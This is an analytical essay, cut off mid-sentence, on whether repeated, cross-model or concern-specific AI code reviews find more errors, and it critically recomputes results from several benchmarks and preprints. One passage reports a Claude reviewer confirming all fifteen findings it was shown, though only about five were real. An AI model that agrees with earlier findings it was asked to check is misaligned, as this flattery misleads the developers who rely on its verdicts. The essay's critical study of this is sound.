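Repeated reviews by one model overlap, but together they can find far more problems than a single review. In *SWR-Bench*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from Google, review 1,000 pull requests up to ten times each and then merge its own reports. One review found 13.9% of the known problems, and ten merged reviews found 30.4%. The paper reports this as a 118.83% increase in recall, which is a gain of 16.5 percentage points. Ten reviews still missed about 70% of the problems.

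### How ten reports become one

The pull requests come from 12 popular Python projects. In half of them, human reviewers had asked for at least one substantial change, for a total of roughly 950 changes. The other half needed none. Zeng and colleagues' method, Multi-Review, runs an existing review tool on the same pull request several times. Another model call then merges the reports, keeping only the points it judges valid. The reviews can run in parallel, so the extra waiting time is mostly the merging, which took 24 seconds for ten reports.

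The merging call is meant to favor problems that several reports share, but it must have kept some that fewer than six of the ten reports included. If each review finds 13.9% of the problems, ten reviews produce 139 correct findings for every 100 problems. At most 23 of those problems could then appear in six or more reports, yet the merged reports contained 30.

Precision barely changed, from 16.9% to 17.1%, while F1 rose from 15.3% to 21.9%. Most of the gain came from the first five reviews, which brought F1 to 20.5%. Five more reviews doubled the cost and added 1.4 points, so Zeng and colleagues recommend stopping at five.

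Merging reviews gives developers more to read, even when precision stays stable. At 17% precision, each real problem comes with almost five false alarms. The reported rates imply about 650 false alarms across the 1,000 pull requests with one review each, and about 1,400 with ten merged reviews each. Some of these may be useful comments, because anything the human reviewers had not asked for counts as a false alarm.

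Repetition can make up for a weaker model. Five merged reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash had a higher F1 than one review by the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro (19.4%). Ten merged reviews by Qwen2.5-7B reached 14.7%, compared with 13.8% for one review by a Qwen2.5 model more than four times its size. Merging reviews from different models also raised F1, but the largest gain in the paper came from merging ten reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash alone.

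Gemini 2.5 Flash also decided which of its own findings matched the known problems. On a sample of 100 reports, however, its decisions agreed well with those of three people.

### Real findings and false alarms recur at different rates

Multi-Review could help a lot because single reviews were so inconsistent. When Zeng and colleagues ran one model five times, only 27 of the known problems turned up in every run. Most of the changes in their collection concern maintainability, such as how to organize the code, which even a careful reviewer may not mention. The same isn't true of security flaws in small programs.

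In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) scanned ten small JavaScript projects five times with each of five Claude configurations. They compared the results with 44 findings from their employer Snyk's rule-based scanner, which reports the same findings every time. Counted separately for each configuration, 158 different Claude findings matched Snyk's list, and 134 of these (85%) appeared in all five scans. Another 161 findings did not match, of which 80 appeared in only one scan and 22 in all five.

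From these counts we can calculate what each way of combining the scans would have produced, added up over the five configurations:

| Method | Findings on Snyk's list | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| One scan, on average | 139 to 153 | 71 |
| Five scans, keep everything | 158 | 161 |
| Five scans, keep only what all five report | 134 | 22 |

Pooling five scans would have added at most 19 findings from the list, along with 90 that were not on it. Keeping only the findings that all five scans reported would have removed more than two thirds of the unlisted findings in an average scan, but also 5 to 19 of the listed ones. For these projects, repeating the scan was more useful for filtering findings than for adding new ones.

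Pooling also adds more findings outside the list with some models than with others. Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort produced only 5, and all of them appeared at least twice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort produced 60, of which 37 appeared only once.

A finding can recur in every scan and still be wrong. In one project, all 25 scans reported that an attacker could insert commands into a database query, but the function only printed the query and returned an empty list. In another project, all 25 scans reported the same type of flaw, but there they were probably right, and Snyk's scanner had missed it. The comparison may also exaggerate how unstable the other findings were. A finding counted as new if the model named a neighboring line in the next scan, whereas a match with Snyk's list required only the right type of vulnerability.

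### What a validation step removes

A further model call can check each finding against the code before a developer sees it. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, tested this on 45 past faults at an online video company that had each caused a financial loss. For each fault, they gave the models the change that introduced it, which averaged about 417 new lines of C++.

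The system used either one or three reviewers, each running Llama 3.1 405B and submitting up to five comments. A merging model combined the comments and was supposed to drop any that only one of the three reviewers had made. A validator then reread the code and rated each remaining comment from 1 to 7 on whether the problem was real, whether it was more than a quibble and how serious it was. Comments with low ratings were deleted.

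Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four selections of code. The table gives the number of faults found, with the false-alarm rate in brackets:

| Code shown to the reviewers | One reviewer | Three reviewers | One, with validation | Three, with validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed lines and direct dependencies | 4 (86%) | 6 (97%) | 2 (77%) | 5 (90%) |
| The whole surrounding function | 7 (80%) | 9 (92%) | 3 (64%) | 5 (89%) |
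| Changes and the code that sets their variables | 12 (83%) | 14 (88%) | 5 (69%) | 9 (75%) |
| The same, plus later uses and called functions | 10 (78%) | 14 (89%) | 7 (72%) | 9 (78%) |

In all eight comparisons, three reviewers found more faults than one but also had a higher false-alarm rate. The rule against comments made by only one reviewer should have removed many false alarms. Either the reviewers made the same mistakes, or the merging model did not apply the rule strictly.

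Validation lowered the false-alarm rate every time, but it also removed correct findings. With the third selection of code, it removed 5 of the 14 faults that three reviewers had found, and 7 of the 12 that one reviewer had found. Lu and colleagues attribute such losses partly to comments with slightly wrong positions and to random variation in the ratings.

They conclude that validation makes additional reviewers worthwhile. Their combined score, calculated like F1 from the share of faults found and the share of comments that were not false alarms, only partly supports this. Without validation, going from one reviewer to three lowered the score for all four selections of code. With validation, the same change raised the score for three of the four. But one reviewer without validation still scored higher than three with validation on every selection except the third, where the scores were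 20.6 and 22.1.

The false-alarm rates are hard to compare with those of other experiments. Any comment about something other than the recorded fault counts as false, even if it is correct. The rate is an average over all 45 changes, and a change without comments counts as zero, so a validator can lower the rate by deleting every comment.

The strength of the validator made a large difference. On the third selection of code, three reviewers running the smaller Llama 3.1 70B found nine faults, but only one was left after the same model validated their comments. When Llama 3.1 405B validated the small model's comments instead, the system reported eight faults with a false-alarm rate of 56%, a better combined score than when the large model did both jobs. A limited budget may therefore be better spent on the validator than on the reviewers.

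With only 45 faults, small differences are weak evidence. Over three runs with the third selection of code, a single reviewer found between 9 and 14 faults, so the improvement from 12 to 14 with three reviewers could be chance. The consistent direction of the differences across the table is stronger evidence, although all four rows use the same faults.

### Paying for errors that a model sometimes finds

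How much five pooled runs help depends on the chance of finding the error in one run:

| Chance in one run | Chance in five runs | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | over 99.9% | 10 |
| 33% | 86% | 53 |
| 10% | 41% | 31 |
| 1% | 5% | 4 |

Repeating a review helps most with errors that the model finds in about a third of its runs. It adds little when the model nearly always finds the error, and five runs are too few to help when the model almost never finds it.

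Repeating a code review can find an error that a model usually misses, but it can also produce false reports. Security researcher Sean Heelan had found a flaw by hand in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The code could keep using a piece of memory after releasing it. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes running OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on the relevant code 100 times. The model found the flaw in 8 runs, reported no flaw in 66 and produced 28 false reports. (These add up to 102, so either one of the counts must be slightly off or some runs produced more than one report.) At 8% per run, it would take 28 runs to have a 90% chance of finding the flaw, and those runs would also produce about eight false reports.

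When Heelan gave o3 a larger part of the code, it found the flaw in only 1 of 100 runs. At that rate, it would take 230 runs to have a 90% chance of finding the flaw. But among the other reports, he found a similar flaw that he had not known about. He could recognize the first flaw immediately because he already knew about it, but an expert has to check a report of an unknown flaw.

### Fifty vulnerabilities chosen because detection varies

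*Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested 50 models ten times on each of 50 publicly known vulnerabilities, a total of 25,000 runs. The researchers chose vulnerabilities that models detect in some runs and miss in others.

If a model has a fixed 30% chance of detecting a vulnerability, the number of detections in ten runs follows a binomial distribution with an average of three. The researchers estimated such chances with item response theory, a method from educational testing that uses a person's abilities and a problem's difficulty to predict whether the person will solve it. The actual totals varied more than the binomial distribution predicts. They were too often close to zero or ten, because a model's runs on the same vulnerability tended to have the same result.

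The researchers therefore used a beta-binomial model, which draws each chance at random from a range around the predicted value. They estimate κ, which describes the extra variation, at about 6.8. In the most common notation, a lower κ means more variation, and the correlation between runs is 1 / (κ + 1), which would be 0.13 here. If the paper uses κ in this sense, ten runs with an average 30% chance of finding a vulnerability will all miss it about 11% of the time, compared with 2.8% under the binomial distribution. Ten reports of "no findings" would then be much weaker evidence that code is safe than under the binomial distribution.

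The strongest model detected 26.7 of the 50 vulnerabilities on average in one pass. The researchers aimed for at least an 80% chance of detecting 45 or more. Reaching that target cost $41 with repeated scans by the strongest model and less than $1 with a mix of cheap models.

The comparison changes both the price per run and the variety of models, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The two prices also cover only the scanning. If the cheap models raise more false alarms, the few minutes a developer spends checking them cost more than the $40 saved.

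The choice of vulnerabilities favors repetition because it includes only those that some runs detect and others miss, where repetition helps most. It excludes vulnerabilities that every run detects and those that no run detects, for which extra runs would find nothing new. The 45-of-50 target may be unreachable on an ordinary collection of errors.

### Errors that dozens of reviews miss

Dong did not select the 110 faulty solutions to short Python exercises in this way. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 10.7% of them with one review, about 21% with four and 30.0% with eight. If every faulty solution had the same 10.7% chance of being flagged in each review, eight reviews would have flagged 60% of them.

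The eighth review still added 1.9 percentage points, so the curve had not flattened. However, 40 reviews by models from six families left 32 of the 110 programs unflagged, a detection rate of 71%, well short of the 90% target in the vulnerability experiment. For 25 of these 32, the two AI raters judged that the task description doesn't specify the correct result, and repeating the review can't supply the missing information.

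Repeating the review added even less for a stronger Anthropic model that Dong ran at temperature zero. Over eight reviews, its verdict varied on only 3 of the 110 faulty programs.

Each additional review is also another chance to flag a correct program. After eight reviews, GPT-5.6 Terra had flagged 16% of the correct exercise programs. Pooling 20 reviews from three model families raised the share of programs flagged to 48% for faulty ones and 36% for correct ones. The gap between the two rates (Youden's J) fell slightly, from 0.14 to 0.12.

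The same problem is clearer in the scientific programs. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 62% of the faulty programs and 20% of the correct ones after one review, and 73% and 36% after eight. The seven additional reviews caught about nine more faulty programs but wrongly flagged about 24 more correct ones, which lowered J from 0.42 to 0.37.

A better reviewer can avoid this trade-off. In a comparison that Dong had not planned in advance, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Terra each reviewed the exercise programs four times. GPT-6 Astra flagged 11.5 percentage points more of the faulty programs than GPT-5.6 Terra did, and almost the same share of the correct ones. Increasing GPT-5.6 Terra's reviews from four to eight raised the share of faulty programs it flagged by only about 9 points, and raised the share of correct programs it flagged from about 11% to 16%.

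## A second review in the same conversation, in a fresh one, and by another model

Song compared second reviews done in the same conversation, in a fresh session and by another model, all on the same 30 texts. A second review in the same conversation scored lowest and was the only arrangement that did significantly worse than a fresh session. One fresh-session review plus one by GPT-5.4 found more errors than two fresh-session reviews, though perhaps only because GPT-5.4 is the better reviewer.

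### Ten arrangements and 150 planted errors

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. In separate sessions, it then planted five errors in each: a wrong fact, a contradiction, a problem in practical use, something a reader could misunderstand and an omission. For example, it changed a program that counts business days so that it included Saturdays, and in one script it credited OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic had created. As in Tsui's main experiment, the model did not make these errors while trying to get things right.

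Each arrangement reviewed every text three times, for a total of 900 sessions. Song left out 14 cross-model sessions that failed and one run of 30 sessions whose origin is doubtful. These are the averages for the rest:

| Reviewer | What it received | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Text and request | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Text only | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
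| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text only | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Claude, fresh session | Text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Claude, same conversation | Text and whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text only | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text and request | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text and request | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude, fresh session | Text and request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
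| Claude, second pass | Text, whole conversation and first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Song calculated F1 for each session and then averaged the scores, so the last column differs slightly from the harmonic mean of the two columns before it.

Song tested the other nine arrangements against Claude's fresh-session review of the text alone. After correction for nine comparisons, only the second pass differed significantly, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. GPT-5.4's lead of 3.7 points could easily be due to chance, though a test on 30 texts can also miss a real difference.

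The score may also understate the value of the second pass. The prompt asked the model to focus on parts it had not mentioned before, so a model that followed it would leave out errors it had already reported. The score seems to cover only the second list, since combining the two lists should not reduce the number of errors found. A developer would keep both lists. In the first run, a same-conversation review and a second pass together found 53 of the 150 errors, or 35%.

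F1 was 27.1% in the same conversation and 28.6% in a fresh session, where Claude saw neither the conversation nor the request. When Claude started fresh but still saw the request, F1 was 23.8%. On these figures, leaving the conversation lowered F1 by 3.3 points and removing the request raised it by 4.8. Song did not test the first difference for significance, and the second was not significant, but the results don't support the idea that the earlier conversation biases a review.

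The experiment also doesn't test the label effect that Tsui measured. As written, Song's script pastes the text into the message that asks for the review, so Claude reads the text in a user's message even when the review takes place in the original conversation.

### How the claim for fresh sessions shrank

Song had made a stronger claim in the first version of *Cross-Context Review* (2026), which covered the four Claude arrangements. It gave the fresh session an F1 of 28.6% and the same conversation 24.6%, called the difference significant and stated that the ranking held in all three runs. The F1 scores for each run, which Song published later, contradict this:

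| Arrangement | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, text only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| Same conversation | 25.7% | 28.6% | 19.4% (excluded) |
| Fresh session, text and request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% |
| Second pass | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% |

The fresh session came first only in run 1, which was also the only run that Song had tested for significance.

Song excluded the third same-conversation run after an audit. In that run, 92% of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they may not be unedited model output. It was also the weakest same-conversation run, and excluding it raised the average to 27.1%. The difference from the fresh session would arise by chance about 2% of the time with that run included (before any correction) and 26% of the time without it.

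The revised preprint claims only that a second review works better in a fresh session than in the same conversation. Even this claim depends mostly on run 1, where the fresh session led by 18.5 points. It led by 2.5 points in run 2 and trailed by 0.2 in run 3.

The other Claude records are hard to check too. Claude Code, the agent that ran these reviews, copied the findings into files without keeping the raw output, and Song describes the records as unverified. In run 1, Claude also wrote 20 of its 30 fresh-session reviews in English, while most of the other reviews were in Korean. The automatic matcher looks for keywords from Korean descriptions, so it may miss correct findings in English. On the other hand, Claude may reason better in English. Song wrote all of these preprints alone, and the earlier ones have had no peer review.

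### Which errors two reviews share

Two reviewers with similar scores can still find different errors. Song measures this with the Jaccard overlap:

Jaccard overlap = errors found by both reviews / errors found by at least one

In run 1, Claude's fresh-session review found 56 of the 150 errors, and GPT-5.4 found 64 when it also received only the text. They shared 35, so together they found 56 + 64 − 35 = 85 (56.7%). The Jaccard overlap is 35/85, or 41%. It determines how much the pair gains:

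errors found by the pair = average of the two reviews × 2 / (1 + Jaccard overlap)

Here that is 60 × 2 / 1.41 = 85. The pair finds twice the average if the reviews don't overlap, and the second review adds nothing if they overlap completely.

If the two reviews had been independent, they would both have caught about 150 × (56/150) × (64/150) = 24 of the same errors, and together they would have caught 96. They actually caught 85, as one would expect when the same errors are easy for both models to catch.

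Two fresh-session reviews by Claude found 64 errors (42.7%), of which the second review added only 8. Pairing the first Claude review with one by GPT-5.4 instead added 29, for a total of 85 (56.7%). The mixed pair's 14-point lead is statistically significant. Song's figures come from an unusually good run, in which Claude found 56 errors, compared with 37 and 29 in the other two. Still, across all combinations of runs, every mixed pair found more errors (44.7% to 56.7%) than any pair of Claude reviews (30.0% to 42.7%).

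But GPT-5.4 found more errors than Claude when each reviewed alone, so we would expect it to add more as a second reviewer. The better comparison is with two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 texts for which none of these sessions failed, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors, and one review by each model found 82. The gain of 4.1 percentage points was not significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 10.

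Why not compare the mixed pair with the average of the two same-model pairs? Because the mixed pair can hardly lose. Suppose Claude misses an error with a chance of x and GPT-5.4 with a chance of y. If separate runs are independent for that error, the mixed pair misses it with a chance of xy, and the two same-model pairs miss it with an average chance of (x² + y²)/2. The difference is

(x² + y²)/2 − xy = (x − y)²/2

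which is never negative. Mixing models is therefore a safe choice for someone who does not know which reviewer is better. For someone who does know, Song's data leave open whether mixing beats using the better model twice.

Song also repeated the comparison on published data from ReaLMistake, a collection of model answers with known errors. Two reviews by different models found 0.5 percentage points more of the faulty answers than two by the same model, a difference that could be due to chance. This is weak evidence against the main result, because the models were from early 2024 or before and the two same-model reviews used different prompts. In the main experiment, adding one review by a third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the total only from 85 errors to 87.

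When Song compared reviews text by text, two fresh-session reviews by Claude overlapped by 52% on average, two same-conversation reviews by 62%, and one of each by 60%. So starting a new conversation didn't change which errors Claude found any more than repeating the review did. Claude's fresh-session reviews overlapped less with those by other models, at 46% for GPT-5.4 and 37% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

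Low overlap does not always mean that each reviewer adds something. If one reviewer finds 20 errors and another finds the same 20 plus 40 more, the overlap is only 33%, but the first reviewer is redundant. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the fewest errors, which probably explains part of its low overlap with Claude.

Song cannot rule out that GPT-5.4 had access to the answer key. The model ran inside Codex, which can read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. However, none of GPT-5.4's findings mentions the key.

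### Code, tutorials and the original request

The average scores hide a difference between code and other texts. These are the F1 scores by category:

| Category | Claude, fresh session, text only | GPT-5.4, text only | GPT-5.4, text and request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 40.7% | 29.8% | 37.2% |
| Tutorials | 24.5% | 40.7% | 42.1% |
| Presentation scripts | 20.7% | 25.8% | 15.4% |

All six cross-model arrangements scored higher than all four Claude arrangements on tutorials, but on code, Claude's fresh-session review did better than reviews by every other model. Song suggests that Claude understands its own programming patterns better than an outside model does, and recommends same-model review for projects that are mainly code.

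There is little evidence for that advice. Claude led on code because it raised fewer false alarms, with a precision of 46.9% compared with 35.6% for GPT-5.4 when it saw the request. GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the errors (40.0% compared with 36.7%), so a developer who worries most about missed bugs would prefer it. Each category contains only ten texts, and Song did not test these differences for significance.

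A small experiment on code suggests the opposite. In August 2026, the blogger clementzach had two cheap models, one from OpenAI and one from Google, write solutions to about 400 short Python exercises, then review both their own and each other's. A reviewer's odds of noticing a real bug were about a third lower when it had written the program itself. But the share of programs that still failed after repair didn't measurably differ, because reviews rarely led to a failing program being fixed or a working one being broken.

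Reviewers from other companies also raise false alarms because of gaps in their knowledge. Song counted 187 such cases among their 1,995 false alarms (9.4%). In 136 of them, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool in Claude's text did not exist. Song got these counts from a keyword search and did not check them by hand.

It remains unclear whether reviewers should see the original request. Withholding it raised F1 by 3.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and lowered it by 0.2 for GPT-5.4. Eight of the 14 failed sessions were Gemini 2.5 Flash reviews without the request. If failures are counted as reviews that found nothing, that model's gain falls to 0.9 points. GPT-5.4's F1 changed little overall, but without the request it fell from 37.2% to 29.8% on code and rose from 15.4% to 25.8% on presentation scripts.

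All four models had higher recall, by 1.4 to 5.3 points, when they reviewed without seeing the user's request. Planted errors may favor this arrangement, because a reviewer can notice that a business-day program counts Saturdays, or that a script names the wrong company, without knowing what the user asked for. But reading the request can help a reviewer find the time-zone error in the document program.

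### Questions and further rounds

Human reviewers often ask the writer a question before they finish. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, tested whether this helps Claude, using the same 30 texts. Claude reviewed a text in a fresh session and wrote questions about it. Another session, which had not seen the original conversation either, answered them. A new session then reviewed the text again with the questions and answers at hand. In two simpler versions, the second reviewer saw only the questions or only the text. The table shows the pooled findings of both rounds, as averages per text with five planted errors:

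| Arrangement | Errors found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fresh-session review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 37.6% |
| Second review with questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 29.3% |
| Second review with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 30.3% |
| Two separate fresh-session reviews | 3.10 | 9.70 | 26.3% |

The second round raised roughly 9 to 12 new false alarms for each new error it found, and Song concludes that one round is best. Song wrote in a later paper that the extra rounds did not improve recall, but in these figures recall rose from 53% to about 61% with questions and answers.

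Part of the drop in F1 comes from the scoring. When both reviews reported the same error, Song counted the second report against precision. Two separate reviews produced 5.6 duplicate reports per text, while a single review, which sometimes reported an error more than once, produced 1.4. A merging step would remove these duplicates. Without them, F1 calculated from the average counts is about 41% for one review and 35% for two, so the gap shrinks from 11 points to 6.

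Song got the best result in this experiment, an F1 of 39.3%, by running three fresh-session reviews with no exchange between them and keeping only the findings that at least two reported. As with the repeated Claude scans of JavaScript projects, the extra reviews were useful for filtering.

These scores are not comparable with those in Song's other papers. On the same texts, the fresh-session review has a recall of 53% here and 27% there. Song attributes the higher scores to a new matcher that handles Korean word endings better. But the reviewers also reported 9.3 findings per text instead of 4.5, and a matcher cannot change how many findings a review contains.

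Seeing earlier findings can also make a reviewer too agreeable. In a pilot for *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), Song gave a second Claude session the findings from a first review of three texts and asked it to confirm or reject each one. It confirmed all 15, and so did a third session. The F1 score of 32.9% implies that only about five of them matched a planted error. Some of the others may have been real flaws that nobody had planted, but probably not all of them were.

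Song also used fresh sessions to review a draft of the first preprint, which contained errors that nobody had planted. One session found 15 errors, including numbers in the abstract that did not match the tables. A later session, which concentrated on the references, found ten more. Seven of the 15 references had invented or incorrect author names. Because the later session had a narrower task, its results do not show what a second general review would have found.

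### Different models on one team's code

Stone (2026), in *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, examined 18 sets of reviews that a software team collected between April and June 2026. Between two and four models reviewed each piece of code separately, and a person then decided which findings were real. Of the 154 confirmed defects, 87 (56%) were found by only one model, 43 by two models, and 24 by three or four. No model found more than 64% of the defects in the code it reviewed.

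Stone calculates that one provider's models found 33.6% of all defects on average and that adding a second provider raised this to 57.1%. This exaggerates the gain, because the calculation counts a provider as having missed every defect in code it never reviewed. Part of the increase therefore comes from the second provider reviewing code that the first never saw. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, found 47 of the 100 defects in the code it received, but the calculation counts this as 47 out of 154.

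Stone's overlap figures allow a fairer estimate because they cover only code that both models reviewed. The four pairs with the most data had Jaccard overlaps between 0.32 and 0.45, similar to the 41% between Claude and GPT-5.4 in Song's experiment. By the formula above, each pair together found between 38% and 51% more defects than its two models found separately, on average. A rise from 33.6% to 57.1% would be a larger increase, of 70%.

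The list of confirmed defects comes almost entirely from the models' own reports, so the five providers together found 100% of them by definition, and nobody knows how many defects they all missed. A Claude model helped draft the list and was also one of the reviewers. The team checked the most important claims against the code but not every detail. A false finding that the team missed would probably come from a single model, which would inflate the count of 87.

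Stone could not establish whether repeated passes by one model find different defects, because the team never ran the same model twice on unchanged code. A model that missed some of the 87 defects might have found them on a second run. In SWR-Bench, merging ten reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash alone more than doubled its recall. Stone still recommends using models from different providers over repeating passes with one model, and proposes sending the same request to one model at least ten times to measure how much its findings vary.

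After each first review, the team ran a second pass in the same session, using a fixed prompt that instructed the model to examine the code more critically, check every claim and revise its report. The model changed its report every time, but the revision overwrote the first version, so it is impossible to tell from the records how many defects the second pass added.

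## Reviewers told to look for security, reliability or cost

A team can use the same model for every review and give each reviewer a different concern. Software engineers tried this with human reviewers in the 1990s, and those reviewers often found more errors than people who read in their usual way. But researchers found no significant difference between the perspectives in which errors they caught. Language models have been usefully measured on security reviews, but very little on reliability or cost.

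### Reading as a designer, tester or user

In perspective-based reading, each inspector reads a document from the viewpoint of someone who will later work with it. *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (Basili, Green and colleagues, 1996) tested this on requirements documents, which are written before a program and set out what it should do.

Each inspector had a role and a task with questions to answer. The designer drafted a high-level design, the tester wrote tests for every requirement, and the inspector who represented the user wrote a manual. The tester's questions included whether a similar test for another requirement would give a contradictory result, and whether the test would yield the correct value in the correct units.

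Twelve NASA software developers took part in a pilot and 13 in the main experiment. They first reviewed documents in their usual way, then learned one of the perspectives and used it to review different documents. The researchers had planted 29 errors in a 17-page description of a cash machine, 27 in a 16-page description of a parking garage, and 15 in each of two 27-page documents about NASA's own flight software.

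The reviewers worked alone, so Basili and colleagues estimated what a team would find by pooling the lists of one designer, one tester and one user. *Are the perspectives really different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) summarizes the results. The simulated teams found significantly more errors with the perspectives than without them, in both the general documents and NASA's own. Individuals also found significantly more with the perspectives, but only in the general documents. More experienced reviewers did not do better.

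Everyone used the new method second, so practice may explain part of the gain. Basili and colleagues chose this order because people who have just learned a detailed procedure may keep following it when told to go back to their old one.

The comparison also mixes two possible effects. Drafting a design or writing tests may make any reader more thorough, and a team may gain further if its members notice different errors. The results for NASA's own documents favor the second explanation, because only the teams improved significantly on them. However, individual gains too small to detect among 25 people could also have contributed to the teams' improvement.

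### Do the perspectives find different errors?

Regnell and colleagues tested this with 30 students, who read the cash machine and parking garage documents, ten from each perspective. The three groups did not differ significantly in the share of errors they found, how many they found per hour or which ones they found. A simulation suggested that 30 people were enough to detect even relatively small differences. If every error is equally easy to find from all three perspectives, a mixed team will do no better than three people who all read as testers.

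An earlier experiment in Kaiserslautern had a similar result. Readers given a perspective found more errors than readers without one, but the perspectives did equally well on each of five types of error. The benefit may come mostly from having a procedure. However, readers in Trondheim with more detailed instructions took longer than those with the original ones and did not find more errors.

A reviewer assigned to security or cost resembles a related method more closely. In defect-based reading, each person looks for one type of error, such as inconsistent data types or missing information. Regnell and colleagues list these experiments comparing either method with reading from a checklist or without a fixed method:

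| Experiment | Participants | Readers divided by | Did they find more errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, 1995 | 48, university | Type of error | Yes |
| NASA, 1996 | 25, industry | Perspective | Teams yes, individuals only in general documents |
| Kaiserslautern, 1997 | 51, university | Perspective | Yes |
| Bari, 1997 | 30, university | Type of error | No |
| Strathclyde, 1998 | 50, university | Type of error | In one of two documents |
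| Linköping, 1998 | 24, university | Type of error | No |
| Maryland, 1998 | 66, university | Perspective | Yes, but with lower productivity |
| Lucent, 1998 | 18, industry | Type of error | Yes |

In the 1995 Maryland experiment, readers assigned to look for particular errors found more of those errors than readers without an assignment, and about as many of the others. In the Bari experiment, they did not find more of the errors they were assigned. A later analysis of the five experiments on defect-based reading offers only possible reasons for the different results. One is that the two successful experiments took place in the United States, where people were more familiar with cruise control, the subject of one of the documents.

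Some later papers describe this record more favorably. *On the Impact of the Model-Based Representation of Inconsistencies to Manual Reviews* (Daun, Brings and Weyer, 2017) cites an experiment with 50 students as evidence that perspective-based reviews work better than checklists. That experiment appears to be the Strathclyde one, which divided readers by type of error and found a gain in only one document. But the paper also cites two later replications that support the NASA result.

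### Three perspectives on the document program

Reviewers for security, reliability and cost would ask different questions about the program that copies letters to cloud storage:

| Concern | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Who can open an uploaded letter? | Anyone who has the link |
| Reliability | What happens when a step fails? | After a failed upload, the loop skips the letter without a warning |
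| Cost | How often does the firm pay for the same page? | Every night |

Asking about reliability may also reveal a problem beyond the four errors. If the program can't read a date in a letter, the line that converts the date may stop the whole run and leave the remaining letters unprocessed. The next night, the program could stop at the same letter again.

None of the three questions covers whether the saved appointment time is correct. A tester in Basili and colleagues' sense has a better chance of noticing a wrong time, because a test needs an expected result. To write the expected result for a letter with a 9:00 appointment, the tester has to decide which time zone applies. A role defined by a task can therefore cover errors that a list of concerns leaves out.

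A repair for one concern can also cause a problem for another, so someone has to consider the proposed repairs together. The recognition service may need the public link to fetch the letter, so a security reviewer who simply removes `public=True` could stop the program from working. A reliability reviewer might add automatic retries to the recognition step, and if the service charges for failed attempts, the firm would pay several times for one page.

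### CodeX-Verify and its 29 programs

Rajan (2025), in *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory*, reports that dividing a review by concern raised the accuracy of a system called CodeX-Verify from 32.8% with one reviewer to 72.4% with four. The four reviewers were assigned to correctness, security, performance and style.

The reviewers, which Rajan calls agents, are largely fixed rules that always give the same result for the same code. The security rules search for patterns such as passwords in the code or commands that run text as a program. The performance rules estimate a program's speed mainly from how deeply its loops are nested. A weighted score and some rules about severe findings then determine the verdict.

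Such rules would probably miss most of the errors in the document program. The performance rules wouldn't flag its single loop, and public storage is not among the security patterns that Rajan describes. The correctness rules check for error handling, so they might flag the recognition step, which has none. But they would probably pass the upload step, because it has error handling, although that only skips the letter.

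Rajan tried all 15 combinations of the four reviewers on 29 programs. From the published rates, we can work out that 24 of the programs were faulty and five were sound:

| Reviewers | Faulty programs flagged | Sound programs flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 0 of 24 | 0 of 5 | 17.2% |
| Performance | 0 of 24 | 0 of 5 | 17.2% |
| Security | 1 of 24 | 0 of 5 | 20.7% |
| Correctness | 19 of 24 | 2 of 5 | 75.9% |
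| Correctness and performance | 20 of 24 | 2 of 5 | 79.3% |
| All four | 18 of 24 | 2 of 5 | 72.4% |

Each of the 29 programs accounts for 3.4 percentage points, so the correctness reviewer alone was right about one program fewer than the correctness and performance reviewers together, and one more than all four reviewers together. A reviewer that flagged every program would have been right about 24 of them (82.8%), more than any of the 15 combinations.

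The 32.8% is the average of the four single reviewers, three of which found almost nothing. Rajan also writes that performance and style never block a program on their own, so their low scores are partly a result of the system's design. As the number of reviewers grows, so does the share of combinations that include correctness, from one in four single reviewers to half of the pairs, three quarters of the groups of three, and the full set. Averaging the combinations with and without correctness separately gives a different picture:

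| Number of reviewers | All combinations | With correctness | Without correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.8% | 75.9% | 18.4% |
| 2 | 47.7% | 74.7% | 20.7% |
| 3 | 61.2% | 73.6% | 24.1% |
| 4 | 72.4% | 72.4% | – |

Adding other reviewers to the correctness reviewer lowered accuracy slightly on average. Nearly all of the reported 39.7-point gain comes from comparing the full system with the average of a group of mostly very weak reviewers. Someone who already has the correctness reviewer would gain at most one program out of 29.

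Rajan supports the result with a theorem about mutual information, a measure of how much the reviewers' reports reveal about whether a program is faulty. For two reports A₁ and A₂ and the program's true status B,

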